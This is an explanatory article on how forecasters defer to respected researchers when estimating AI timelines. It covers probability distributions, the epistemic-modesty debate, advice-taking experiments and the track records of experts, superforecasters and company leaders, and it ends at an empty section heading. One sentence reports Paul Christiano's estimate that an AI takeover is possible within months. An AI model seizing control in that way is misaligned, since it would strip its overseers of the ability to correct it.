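# Deferring to respected researchers when forecasting AI timelines

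## What an expert-deference model is and who uses one

An expert-deference model is a way of forecasting that uses other people's judgment as well as one's own. The forecaster picks some experts, estimates what each would say, decides how much weight to give each, and combines the result with their own independent view. People forecasting when advanced AI will arrive often do this, usually in their heads and without calling it a model. They do it because the evidence ranges from chip supply to the economics of research, few people have time to work through it, and those who have still disagree by decades.

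### Timelines and milestones

An *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a *milestone*, meaning a defined capability. For each year, it gives the probability that the milestone arrives by then. The median is the date at which that probability reaches 50%, and the 10th percentile is the date at which it reaches 10%. Forecasters often quote the 80% interval, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile and has an 80% chance of containing the true date. Some quote the mode instead, which is the most likely year. The mode is usually earlier than the median because the milestone could be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today.

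In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher writing for the research group Forethought, shows how much a single date leaves out. His example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of when Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive. TED-AI is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's likeliest year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Ord points out that if someone summarized this forecast as "four years", most listeners would think of something between three and five. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast much earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines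 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Forecast dates cause confusion when they are quoted without their distributions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The year in the title was a modal year; Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence) was 2028. By January 2026 his median had slipped to December 2030, and several newspapers reported the delay by comparing the old mode with newer medians or model outputs, a mistake the group corrected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Comparing the old mode with the new median made Kokotajlo's forecast seem to have moved well over three years, although his median had moved about two and a half.

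Two forecasts can also differ because they are about different things. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his yearly *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027", and gave no definition of AGI. A few months earlier, LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, had given a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. Its organisers defined AGI as AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade Benaich's prediction, compares the two forecasts. Their dates are 23 years apart, but nobody can work out how much the forecasts really differ, because Benaich's has no stated milestone.

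A forecast for one carefully defined milestone may not carry over to another. The November update from Lifland and colleagues centres on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI, and all its authors think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that evidence about the automation of AI research is little help in forecasting TED-AI. People with long timelines tend to expect the step from SAR to TED-AI to be held up by things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. So a reader can accept the SAR forecast and reject the TED-AI one. The November figures are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much.

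### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

*Deference* means moving one's belief toward another person's because that person holds it, not because one has checked an argument for it. A forecaster's *independent impression* is what they would believe from the evidence and arguments without deferring to anyone. Their *all-things-considered view* also includes deference and an allowance for mistakes in their own models.

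In a hypothetical case, a policy analyst spends a month studying the arguments and estimates a 20% chance of TED-AI before 2030. She knows that two researchers whose judgment she trusts would give a higher number. She finds no argument in their work that she had missed, but she thinks they are more likely than she is to be right, so she moves to 35%. Her independent impression is still 20%, but her all-things-considered view is now 35%, and she should use the 35% for planning. The 20% is more useful to a colleague who is collecting opinions, because the 35% already reflects the two researchers' views and the colleague may count them again.

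The vocabulary is older than the present debate. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* (2022), Rolf Nelson complained in a 2008 blog comment that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Hal Finney asked readers to suggest one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky offered "independent impression". A year later the economist Robin Hanson raised a difficulty that still stands. If one person looked up a fact in an encyclopedia last week and another vaguely remembers doing so long ago, it is unclear which of them has an impression and which has only a belief. There are many degrees between checking something yourself and taking someone's word for it, and most opinions about AI timelines probably fall somewhere in the middle.

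"Deference" also has more than one meaning. A commenter called aaron_mai, replying to Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a post on the same forum, noted that some formal work uses the word for adopting the expert's probability outright, while forum users seem to mean something weaker, a shift toward the expert's view. In the weaker sense, a forecaster can become less confident in a claim by deferring to someone who thinks it is probably true. For example, a forecaster at 90% who hears that an expert is at 70% may come down to 80%.

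### The four parts

The analyst did four things to get from 20% to 35%. She chose her people, and in choosing two she gave everybody else a weight of zero. She estimated what each of the two would say about TED-AI before 2030; neither had published a number for exactly that question, so she guessed from their writing and put one at 60% and the other at 35%. She gave them weights of 0.3 and 0.2. And she kept the remaining 0.5 for her own judgment. The simplest way to combine these is a weighted average:

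$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.35$$

With any number of experts this becomes

$$p = w_0\,p_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\hat{p}_i, \qquad w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1,$$

where $p_0$ is the forecaster's independent impression, $w_0$ is the weight on it, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the forecaster's estimate of what expert $i$ would say. The hat matters. A researcher can be wrong about AI, and the forecaster can also be wrong about the researcher.

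The forecaster ignores everyone else if $w_0$ is one and defers completely if it is zero. Some people who think hard about the subject see little wrong with complete deference. Ord, for example, looks at three distributions from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, for the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and remarks that one could do a lot worse than a mixture of the three. Such a mixture is an expert-deference model with no term for one's own view. All three had published their distributions, so nobody had to estimate them. But by the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo had moved later and Erdil earlier, so anyone who wanted their current opinions had to estimate those.

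People also react to experts in ways the formula leaves out. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on Clarke's post, described "anti-deference". If nobody in AI safety takes Gary Marcus seriously, and he argues that deep learning cannot reach AGI, some people in the field may respond by expecting AGI sooner. The formula would need a negative weight to represent this, and few forecasters would want to write one down.

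### Surveys, markets and arguments

A survey gathers answers from a defined group and usually weights them equally. Katja Grace and her colleagues, whose work Ord cites, asked thousands of researchers presenting at the top AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those researchers were included because they had published, regardless of their skill at forecasting. In an expert-deference model, the forecaster instead decides which experts are worth listening to. This is an improvement if the forecaster chooses well, but a forecaster who chooses badly ends up collecting answers they find agreeable.

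Prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Metaculus also pool many views, but the reader doesn't choose the weights. In a market, the weights depend on how much money each trader bets. A reader who trusts the resulting forecast can treat the market or site as one more expert and give it a weight.

Deferring is different from being persuaded, but in practice people are bad at telling which has happened. When an argument persuades someone, their independent impression changes, and it should stay changed if they later find out that a stranger wrote the argument. Emrik, also replying to Clarke, described a person who hears that AI is some number of years away for certain technical reasons and believes they are updating on the reasons, but is in fact using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The reasons have also been filtered by whether the speaker would have mentioned counterarguments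 and by how the listener came to be talking to this person. Clarke admitted to having done this sort of thing often. This creates a risk of double counting in a deference model, since a researcher's view may already have influenced the "independent" term before the forecaster gives that researcher a weight.

### Who defers to whom

Clarke wrote the 2022 post because he suspected that only a small fraction of the people quoting timelines had formed them independently. If so, everyone might be updating on everyone else while all the knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Evan Gaensbauer replied that around 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI was about to cross some threshold, and said they believed it because smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head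 of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen people had provided roughly one person's evidence, and almost none of them could or would explain the reasoning.

The post also launched a survey, and Clarke (2023) reported the results in *Deference on AI timelines*. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites with overlapping memberships, said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. They could name themselves. Clarke and a collaborator, McCaffary, counted how many respondents named each person. They also calculated a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The two methods ranked people in a slightly different order but gave the same broad picture.

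Respondents named themselves and Cotra most, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra had written the "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with biological brains to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as any remaining answer, or more. Metaculus and the Grace surveys were named less often than Clarke had expected. He didn't regret either result, and said that many of the surveys' respondents seemed to hold inconsistent views and that forecasting AGI is not an AI researcher's job.

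Clarke judged that several of the most-named people relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so he regrouped the answers into five clusters. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors framework into one, named after the foundation Open Philanthropy. The others were Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Kokotajlo alone, respondents' own views, and everyone else. Excluding the respondents themselves, three of the five most-named people are in the Open Philanthropy cluster, so someone who listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano used all three choices on a single cluster.

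This is a rough measurement. Anyone who saw the post could answer, and Clarke doubted that the 91 respondents represented even the forums' own users. The survey recorded ranks rather than weights, so a respondent who takes nine-tenths of a forecast from Cotra looks the same as one who takes two-fifths. Respondents also had no shared standard for how much checking turns deference into a view of one's own. The errors probably make the community look more independent than it was. Clarke thought some people might have claimed an inside view because it is cool to have one, and a commenter suggested reading the results as showing whom people *claim* to defer to. Clarke also suspected that some of the less-named people themselves deferred to the more-named ones. Other groups chose differently, and another commenter noted that the research institute Epoch AI gave Metaculus more weight and Cotra less.

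The practice has continued since the survey. In spring 2026, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charted how the median forecasts of 13 named people, including Kokotajlo, Cotra and Hassabis, had changed since 2023. The forecasts were for roughly the same milestone, AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans, though the author admitted that this definition fit some of them only loosely. He preferred to learn from this group over more famous people, who seldom give precise forecasts or update them, because he thought its members had the best track records. He gave a reason for his choice of experts but did not assign them weights. Professional forecasters also defer to experts. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo set one input to his model partly by deferring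 to two researchers he respects.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the forecasts that people revised in response. They include one from Christiano, who ranked near the top of Clarke's count in 2022 and now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Anyone who gave his view weight in 2022 and has not checked it since is deferring to an opinion he has revised.

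## Whether to defer, and how far

Before estimating anyone else's view, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give other people's views at all. The policy analyst in the earlier example, who ended up at 35%, would have stayed at 20% if she had ignored the two researchers and gone to 50% if she had deferred to them entirely, keeping their relative weights the same. The evidence about AI is the same in all three cases, and only her opinion of her own judgment compared with theirs differs.

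### Complete deference

Complete deference has an exact definition, which goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman (1988). A forecaster treats someone as an *expert* on a claim $H$ if, for every number $x$,

$$P(H \mid \text{the expert's probability for } H \text{ is } x) = x.$$

Here $P$ is the forecaster's own probability and the bar means "given that". Let $H$ be the claim that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will exist by the end of 2028. A forecaster who learns that the expert puts $H$ at 70% moves to 70%, whatever their earlier probability was. The principle also covers an expert who hasn't spoken yet. A forecaster who thinks the expert is equally likely to say 60% or 80% should already be at 70%, so a deference model can use estimates of what people would say.

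In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga points out that this kind of trust has two parts: trust in what the other person knows, and trust in how they reason from it. He imagines a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain because she doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He trusts her reasoning completely, but he would be foolish to adopt her 5%. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga's word for an adviser whom one trusts in this way is a *guru*:

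$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser has probabilities } P') = P'(H \mid X),$$

where $X$ is whatever the forecaster knows and the adviser doesn't.

The difference matters when news arrives quickly. Suppose a researcher gave SAR a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 before METR published its November estimate of Anthropic's pace. In December, someone who treats her as an expert still uses 40%, while someone who treats her as a guru asks what she would say after reading METR's estimate. If she would think such an estimate twice as likely if SAR arrives by then as if it doesn't, her odds go from 40:60 to 80:60, and the number to adopt is 57%. Working this out requires knowing something about how she reasons as well as her last published figure.

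Elga thinks that hardly anyone deserves complete deference of either kind. He would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but would conclude that she was crazy if she predicted a rain of eggplants. Similarly, a forecaster might accept any probability between 10% and 90% from a trusted researcher on SAR by 2028, but start to doubt the researcher if told that SAR has existed in secret since 2019. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* proves that a forecaster with two experts can't in general plan both to match either expert when they hear from only one and to average the two when they differ. In practice, then, the choice is about partial deference.

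### The case for giving one's own view little weight

Gregory Lewis, who was then working on catastrophic biological risks, argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should mostly defer. He thinks a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other *epistemic peer*, meaning roughly someone who is as likely to be right. With $n$ peers, the weight on one's own view, $w_0$, is then $1/(n+1)$. It should be lower still if the others know more.

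His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have told each other everything they noticed, and Adam is still at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knows only these numbers, and that the two are equally reliable, would do best to say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, the outsider's estimates would be more accurate than either Adam's or Beatrice's. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, so he should say 60% too. He has also seen the shape of the leaves, but his 80% already takes that into account, so adjusting the average for it would count it twice.

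Elga reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would happen if people did favour their own judgement. Two friends watch a series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. After enough races, that friend could conclude that they are much the better judge, having learned nothing except that the two disagreed. Elga calls this absurd, and the objection seems hard to avoid if the friends really did start out as equals. But he allows that the details of a particular disagreement can justify favouring yourself. If two friends split a modest dinner bill and one gets \$28 and the other \$280, the first can reasonably suspect that the second made a mistake.

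Most people who forecast AI are not the peers of those who do it full-time. Lewis compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and a specialist's to an atomic clock; once you have read the clock, the sundial adds nothing. The policy analyst thought both researchers were more likely to be right than she was, so on Lewis's view she should give her own view less than a third of the weight. Reducing its weight to a third would move her estimate from 35% to 40%.

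Lewis also advises people who think they have noticed something the specialists missed to estimate what the specialists would believe after hearing about it, which is close to how Elga treats a guru. They should then discount that estimate, because most people who think they have noticed such a thing are wrong. Better still, they can publish the point and see whether anyone changes their mind.

### The case against

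Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this way of thinking in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He says a good reasoner uses all the evidence, including evidence about themselves. Someone who has studied how forecasts go wrong, practised, and noticed where they improved knows more than that they are "a person who thinks they reason well". But the modest reasoner, as he describes them, puts themselves in that broad class and assumes its average reliability. Yudkowsky applies the modest reasoner's rule to dreaming. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually believe they are awake. By that rule, anyone who believes they are awake should give about a 33% chance to being asleep right now, even though a person who is awake has better evidence than that.

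Yudkowsky also thinks that modest people make exceptions without admitting it. When he pointed out to an advocate of modesty that most people believe in God, the answer was "just no", and Yudkowsky wanted to know why he couldn't say the same about some interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Lewis's method requires a lot of judgment, as his reply on religion shows. He gives theism a probability of about 10%. He mostly discounts the number of believers, because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion, because believers are more likely to enter the field. He then gives weight to the tendency of better-informed people to be atheists. These adjustments are sensible, but another modest person could make different ones and reach a different probability. Lewis also concedes that few epistemologists accept a view as strong as his, so a consistent follower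 would have to give it up. He avoids this by exempting modesty from its own rule, an exemption he calls inelegant.

Yudkowsky defers too, but to particular people. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. She wanted to improvise a session and see what happened, while he wanted to write a careful lesson plan. He spent two months on the plan, and it failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her when she has heard his reasons and isn't persuaded. An outsider going by reputation would have backed Yudkowsky, so a general rule of deferring to the more eminent person would have made things worse.

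Lewis and Yudkowsky each say that they haven't seen the other side do better, though both are reporting impressions. Lewis thinks that the best contrarians are like venture capitalists, right more often than chance but still wrong most of the time. Yudkowsky says he would pay serious attention to modesty if its advocates began to outperform everyone else. A review of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) on the blog Bayesian Investor found Yudkowsky's complaints about misuse of the outside view legitimate but thought he had gone "a bit overboard". Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, that a sloppy person who looks for reasons to dismiss the experts will always find some. He also says there that people usually learn that a system is broken by reading the economists who write about it, which means that much of his independence consists of choosing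 which experts to believe.

Lewis has the stronger argument on symmetry, but it depends on being able to identify one's peers and superiors. Yudkowsky's objections are strongest when identifying these people is hard, as it is for AI timelines.

### When nobody is an established expert

Lewis's rule of thumb is to find the people who plausibly know about a question and believe whatever they converge on. If they don't converge, he recommends having little confidence in any answer. They don't converge on AI timelines, so the rule gives a wide distribution and no particular date.

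It is also unclear which people to ask. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Most explosives experts would have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. For AI, the candidates include machine-learning professors, staff at the leading companies and professional forecasters. Lewis suggests checking which group persuades the other when they talk, or what a third party with access to both decided to do. Neither test gives a clear answer on timelines, where prominent forecasters have revised their estimates in both directions.

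Every way of choosing whom to defer to favours some qualities over others. A forecaster who defers to superforecasters favours accuracy on short-range questions. One who defers to the heads of AI companies favours inside information and accepts the commercial interest that comes with it, and one who takes the median view on LessWrong trusts that forum's standards of argument. All three could truthfully say that they were deferring to people who know better, and they could arrive at very different dates. Even picking an expert at random requires someone to decide who is eligible. Forecasters who defer therefore still need opinions about AI timelines, because they have to judge whose view is worth having.

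A lack of proven experts narrows the gap between the forecaster and everyone else. That is a reason for the forecaster to spread weight more evenly across people's views and give some to their own, but it doesn't justify giving their own view most of the weight. Lewis asks anyone who dismisses a group of experts, "How are you better?" If researchers have a poor record of predicting AI, a newcomer with no record is at best equal to them on that point, and probably knows less.

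### Judging experts without judging their arguments

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide between two specialists who contradict each other. The novice can't check most of what either one says. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help: the arguments the two make in front of the novice, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

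A novice who can't follow the substance of an argument can sometimes still see that one specialist answers every objection and the other never manages to, which is some evidence about who knows more. Goldman warns that a polished presentation can give the same impression. This is a risk with AI timelines, because people meet most of the arguments in podcasts and blog posts.

Agreement is worth less than it looks. Suppose researcher X believes claim $H$ and researcher Y then agrees. Together their beliefs favour $H$ by the ratio

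$$\frac{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid H)}{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ does, and } H)}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ does, and not } H)}.$$

If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction equals one and Y's agreement adds nothing. This holds even if Y agrees with X only some of the time. Y's agreement adds something if Y might have caught X's mistake, for instance by trying out objections that X had never considered. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. But Gaensbauer's dozen acquaintances, who were repeating people they trusted, come close to Goldman's case.

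Goldman illustrates bias with a comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs. Studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and those with drug-company sponsors 5%. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for outsiders to notice, because everyone they might ask has it. People who work on AI risk, like people who sell AI, have chosen careers that make more sense if AI is coming soon.

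Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only a specialist can assess today. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Few people can predict it now, but anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. But the AI milestones people care about most haven't arrived, so a forecaster has to judge researchers on nearer questions and hope that skill at those carries over.

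People can judge expertise without judging the arguments, but only up to a point. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Even if Ann sets that disagreement aside when judging how reliable Beth is in general, they also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those too. So Ann doesn't count Beth as a peer on this subject, however clever Beth is. Elga infers that on tangled questions, the people we count as peers are mostly those who already agree with us. AI timelines are tangled in the same way. Someone who expects AI research to automate itself will usually think that economists who expect bottlenecks have misunderstood several related things, and the economists will usually think the same of them.

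Elga thinks this is reasonable, and it may be, given how much Ann believes about ethics. But the same behavior can mislead a forecaster. If a forecaster's independent impression is 2030, and this leads them to choose advisers who also say 2030, averaging their views will produce 2030 and make it look better supported than it is.

### What people do with advice

Psychologists have measured how far people defer when the answer is a number. In the standard experiment a participant, whom researchers call the judge, estimates something such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees another person's estimate and can revise. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

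$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

A judge who guesses 300 km, is advised that the answer is 400 km and settles on 330 km has moved 30% of the way to the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. With a single adviser, this equals the weight on an expert in a deference model. Jaquiery explains in *Context of advice* that an adviser who is at least as accurate as the judge deserves a weight of at least 0.5 if both people's estimates are centred on the truth and their errors are independent.

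Most people give advice less weight than that. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute this to *egocentric discounting*, or favouring one's own opinion over other people's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. They cite an earlier figure of about 0.3 from Soll and Larrick (2009). They also found signs that journals had favoured studies with higher weights, so the true average may be lower. When participants had reason to think the advice was good, the average rose to 0.48.

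Giving an adviser's forecast too little weight does little harm when the adviser and the judge are equally accurate and their errors are independent. A weight of 0.39 instead of the ideal 0.5 raises the expected squared error by only about 5%. The harm is much larger when the adviser is clearly better. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight is 0.8, and using 0.48 instead raises the expected squared error by 64%.

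Responses to advice also vary more than the average suggests. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. They found that people most often compromise and seldom adopt the advice outright, but that in some studies they ignored it more often than they compromised. On the usual measure, researchers typically record a judge who moves *away* from the advice as a zero, so the anti-deference that Miller described would look like indifference.

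In the experiments in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, judges saw two, four or eight opinions and heavily discounted the ones furthest from their own. The advice still improved their judgments, though less than it could have. Yaniv et al. (2012) suggest that the distortion comes from having a prior opinion. A forecaster can guard against this by deciding how much weight to give each expert before looking at their dates.

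These results carry over to AI timelines only in part. A stranger's guess at a distance is independent of the judge's, but a forecaster may already have absorbed the researcher's arguments, in which case moving only a little further toward the researcher's view may be correct. Experimenters can also look up the true distance and see when more deference would have helped, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of TED-AI. Bailey and colleagues found that when participants knew nothing informative about the adviser, they gave the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. If timelines belong with the uncertain questions, people may not be discounting advice about them at all. Jaquiery adds, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, that caution which loses points in a laboratory can be sensible outside it,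 where trusting the wrong person may do great harm. The experiments are a good reason to suspect oneself of underweighting people one believes to be much better informed, but they can't determine how much weight to give them.

### When to defer more, and when less

How far to defer depends largely on how much the forecaster and the researcher differ in accuracy, and on whether the forecaster can tell. Soll and Larrick's model of advice-taking includes these two factors and a third, how much the two people's information overlaps. Suppose two people estimate the year in which SAR will arrive, and their errors are independent and centred on the truth. A simple average beats the better person's estimate unless the other's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. At that ratio, the best weighted average still gives the weaker forecaster a quarter of the weight. But if their errors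 have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the weaker one learned the subject from the stronger one's blog, the weaker one's best share falls to about 6%. This is a reason for newcomers to defer heavily, especially if they have done all their reading in one place.

The case for deferring is also stronger when the expert has information the forecaster can't get, such as an AI company's internal results, and when the question is close to the expert's daily work. An engineer who builds coding agents deserves more weight on when AI will take over coding than on when it will match top experts in every field. Tadepalli's objection to the November forecasts depended on the same difference between milestones.

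A forecaster should defer less to people they chose mainly for agreeing with them, or whose reasoning already makes up most of the forecaster's view. They should also defer less when they know something important that the expert doesn't and can't tell how the expert would react to it.

How far to defer also depends on what the forecast is for. Lewis thinks people should act on their all-things-considered view but let their own view guide their research, even when they expect that view to be wrong, because somebody has to look for what the experts have missed. Someone with a week to choose between two jobs doesn't have that reason to rely on their own view, and has little chance of learning as much as the specialists in that time.

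A forecaster who adopts a researcher's estimate without understanding the reasons behind it also can't tell how the next METR result should change it, and has to wait for the researcher to publish again. When forecasters revise their dates every few months, even a partial understanding of the arguments helps, because it lets the forecaster update the estimate in the meantime.

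## How accurate the candidates have been on AI

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice has about an expert. Track records on AI were of little use until recently because few forecasts could be checked. Enough can now be checked to compare several kinds of candidate: individual timelines researchers, AI researchers in general, superforecasters (people who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments), heads of AI companies, prediction platforms, and AI systems built to forecast. Most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

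### The last eighteen months

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts that he and others had made since early 2025. For most questions, he compared a group's central forecast of, for example, a benchmark score or a company's revenue with what had happened by October 2026. For his own forecasts, he also checked whether the outcome fell inside the interval he had given. This method shows whose forecasts of progress were too slow and roughly by how much. It is less good at showing who was well calibrated because, unlike a formal score, it doesn't use every probability a forecaster gave.

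Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, though only slightly. Todd reckons that when a leader promised something in six months, people who assumed it would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
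| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | \$90 billion (superforecasters) | \$100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
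| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | \$38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about \$65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so most people missed by more than he did.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

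He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been thinking of it as two percentage points. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. But like most forecasters, he expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he sees none.

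Other people have judged the company leaders more harshly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website's tally of high-profile public predictions, had settled five by September and marked four of them as misses. They included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of notable forecasts about that year, also has more overestimates than underestimates. These lists conflict with Todd's view less than they seem to, because a ledger of hits and misses counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a failure, while Todd would call it slightly too fast. People also collect striking predictions and leave out the leaders' duller ones, which may be more accurate. But Todd worked out his six-to-eighteen-month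 adjustment after seeing the outcomes, so it hasn't been tested on new predictions.

### The 2022 tournament

An older comparison between experts and superforecasters gives a similar ranking. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Over four months they made forecasts, argued in teams and wrote rationales meant to change each other's minds. For questions that nobody could check for decades, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

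The superforecasters and the experts had very different timelines. Both groups forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%. The samples were very small, but the ninefold difference for 2030 is hard to attribute to noise alone.

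Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores some of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Four of these were about AI, and the table shows how much probability each group gave to what later happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
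| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, superforecasters more so. On the four questions, the experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. The questions are not independent, because anyone who had foreseen how quickly large language models would improve would have done well on all of them. If they amount to a single question, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only between two and four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be overwhelming evidence, but that calculation requires the questions to be independent.

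The experts also had no general advantage over the superforecasters, and the two groups were almost equally accurate across the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by the time of the check. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected \$4.50, and the real price was \$7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. These were different experts from the ones on AI, but perhaps people who specialise in a technology tend to expect a lot from it, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but not on hydrogen.

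Two results are reasons for caution about relying on a single prominent forecaster. Individual participants, expert or not, were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, by about one standard deviation.

### Superforecasters have changed their minds

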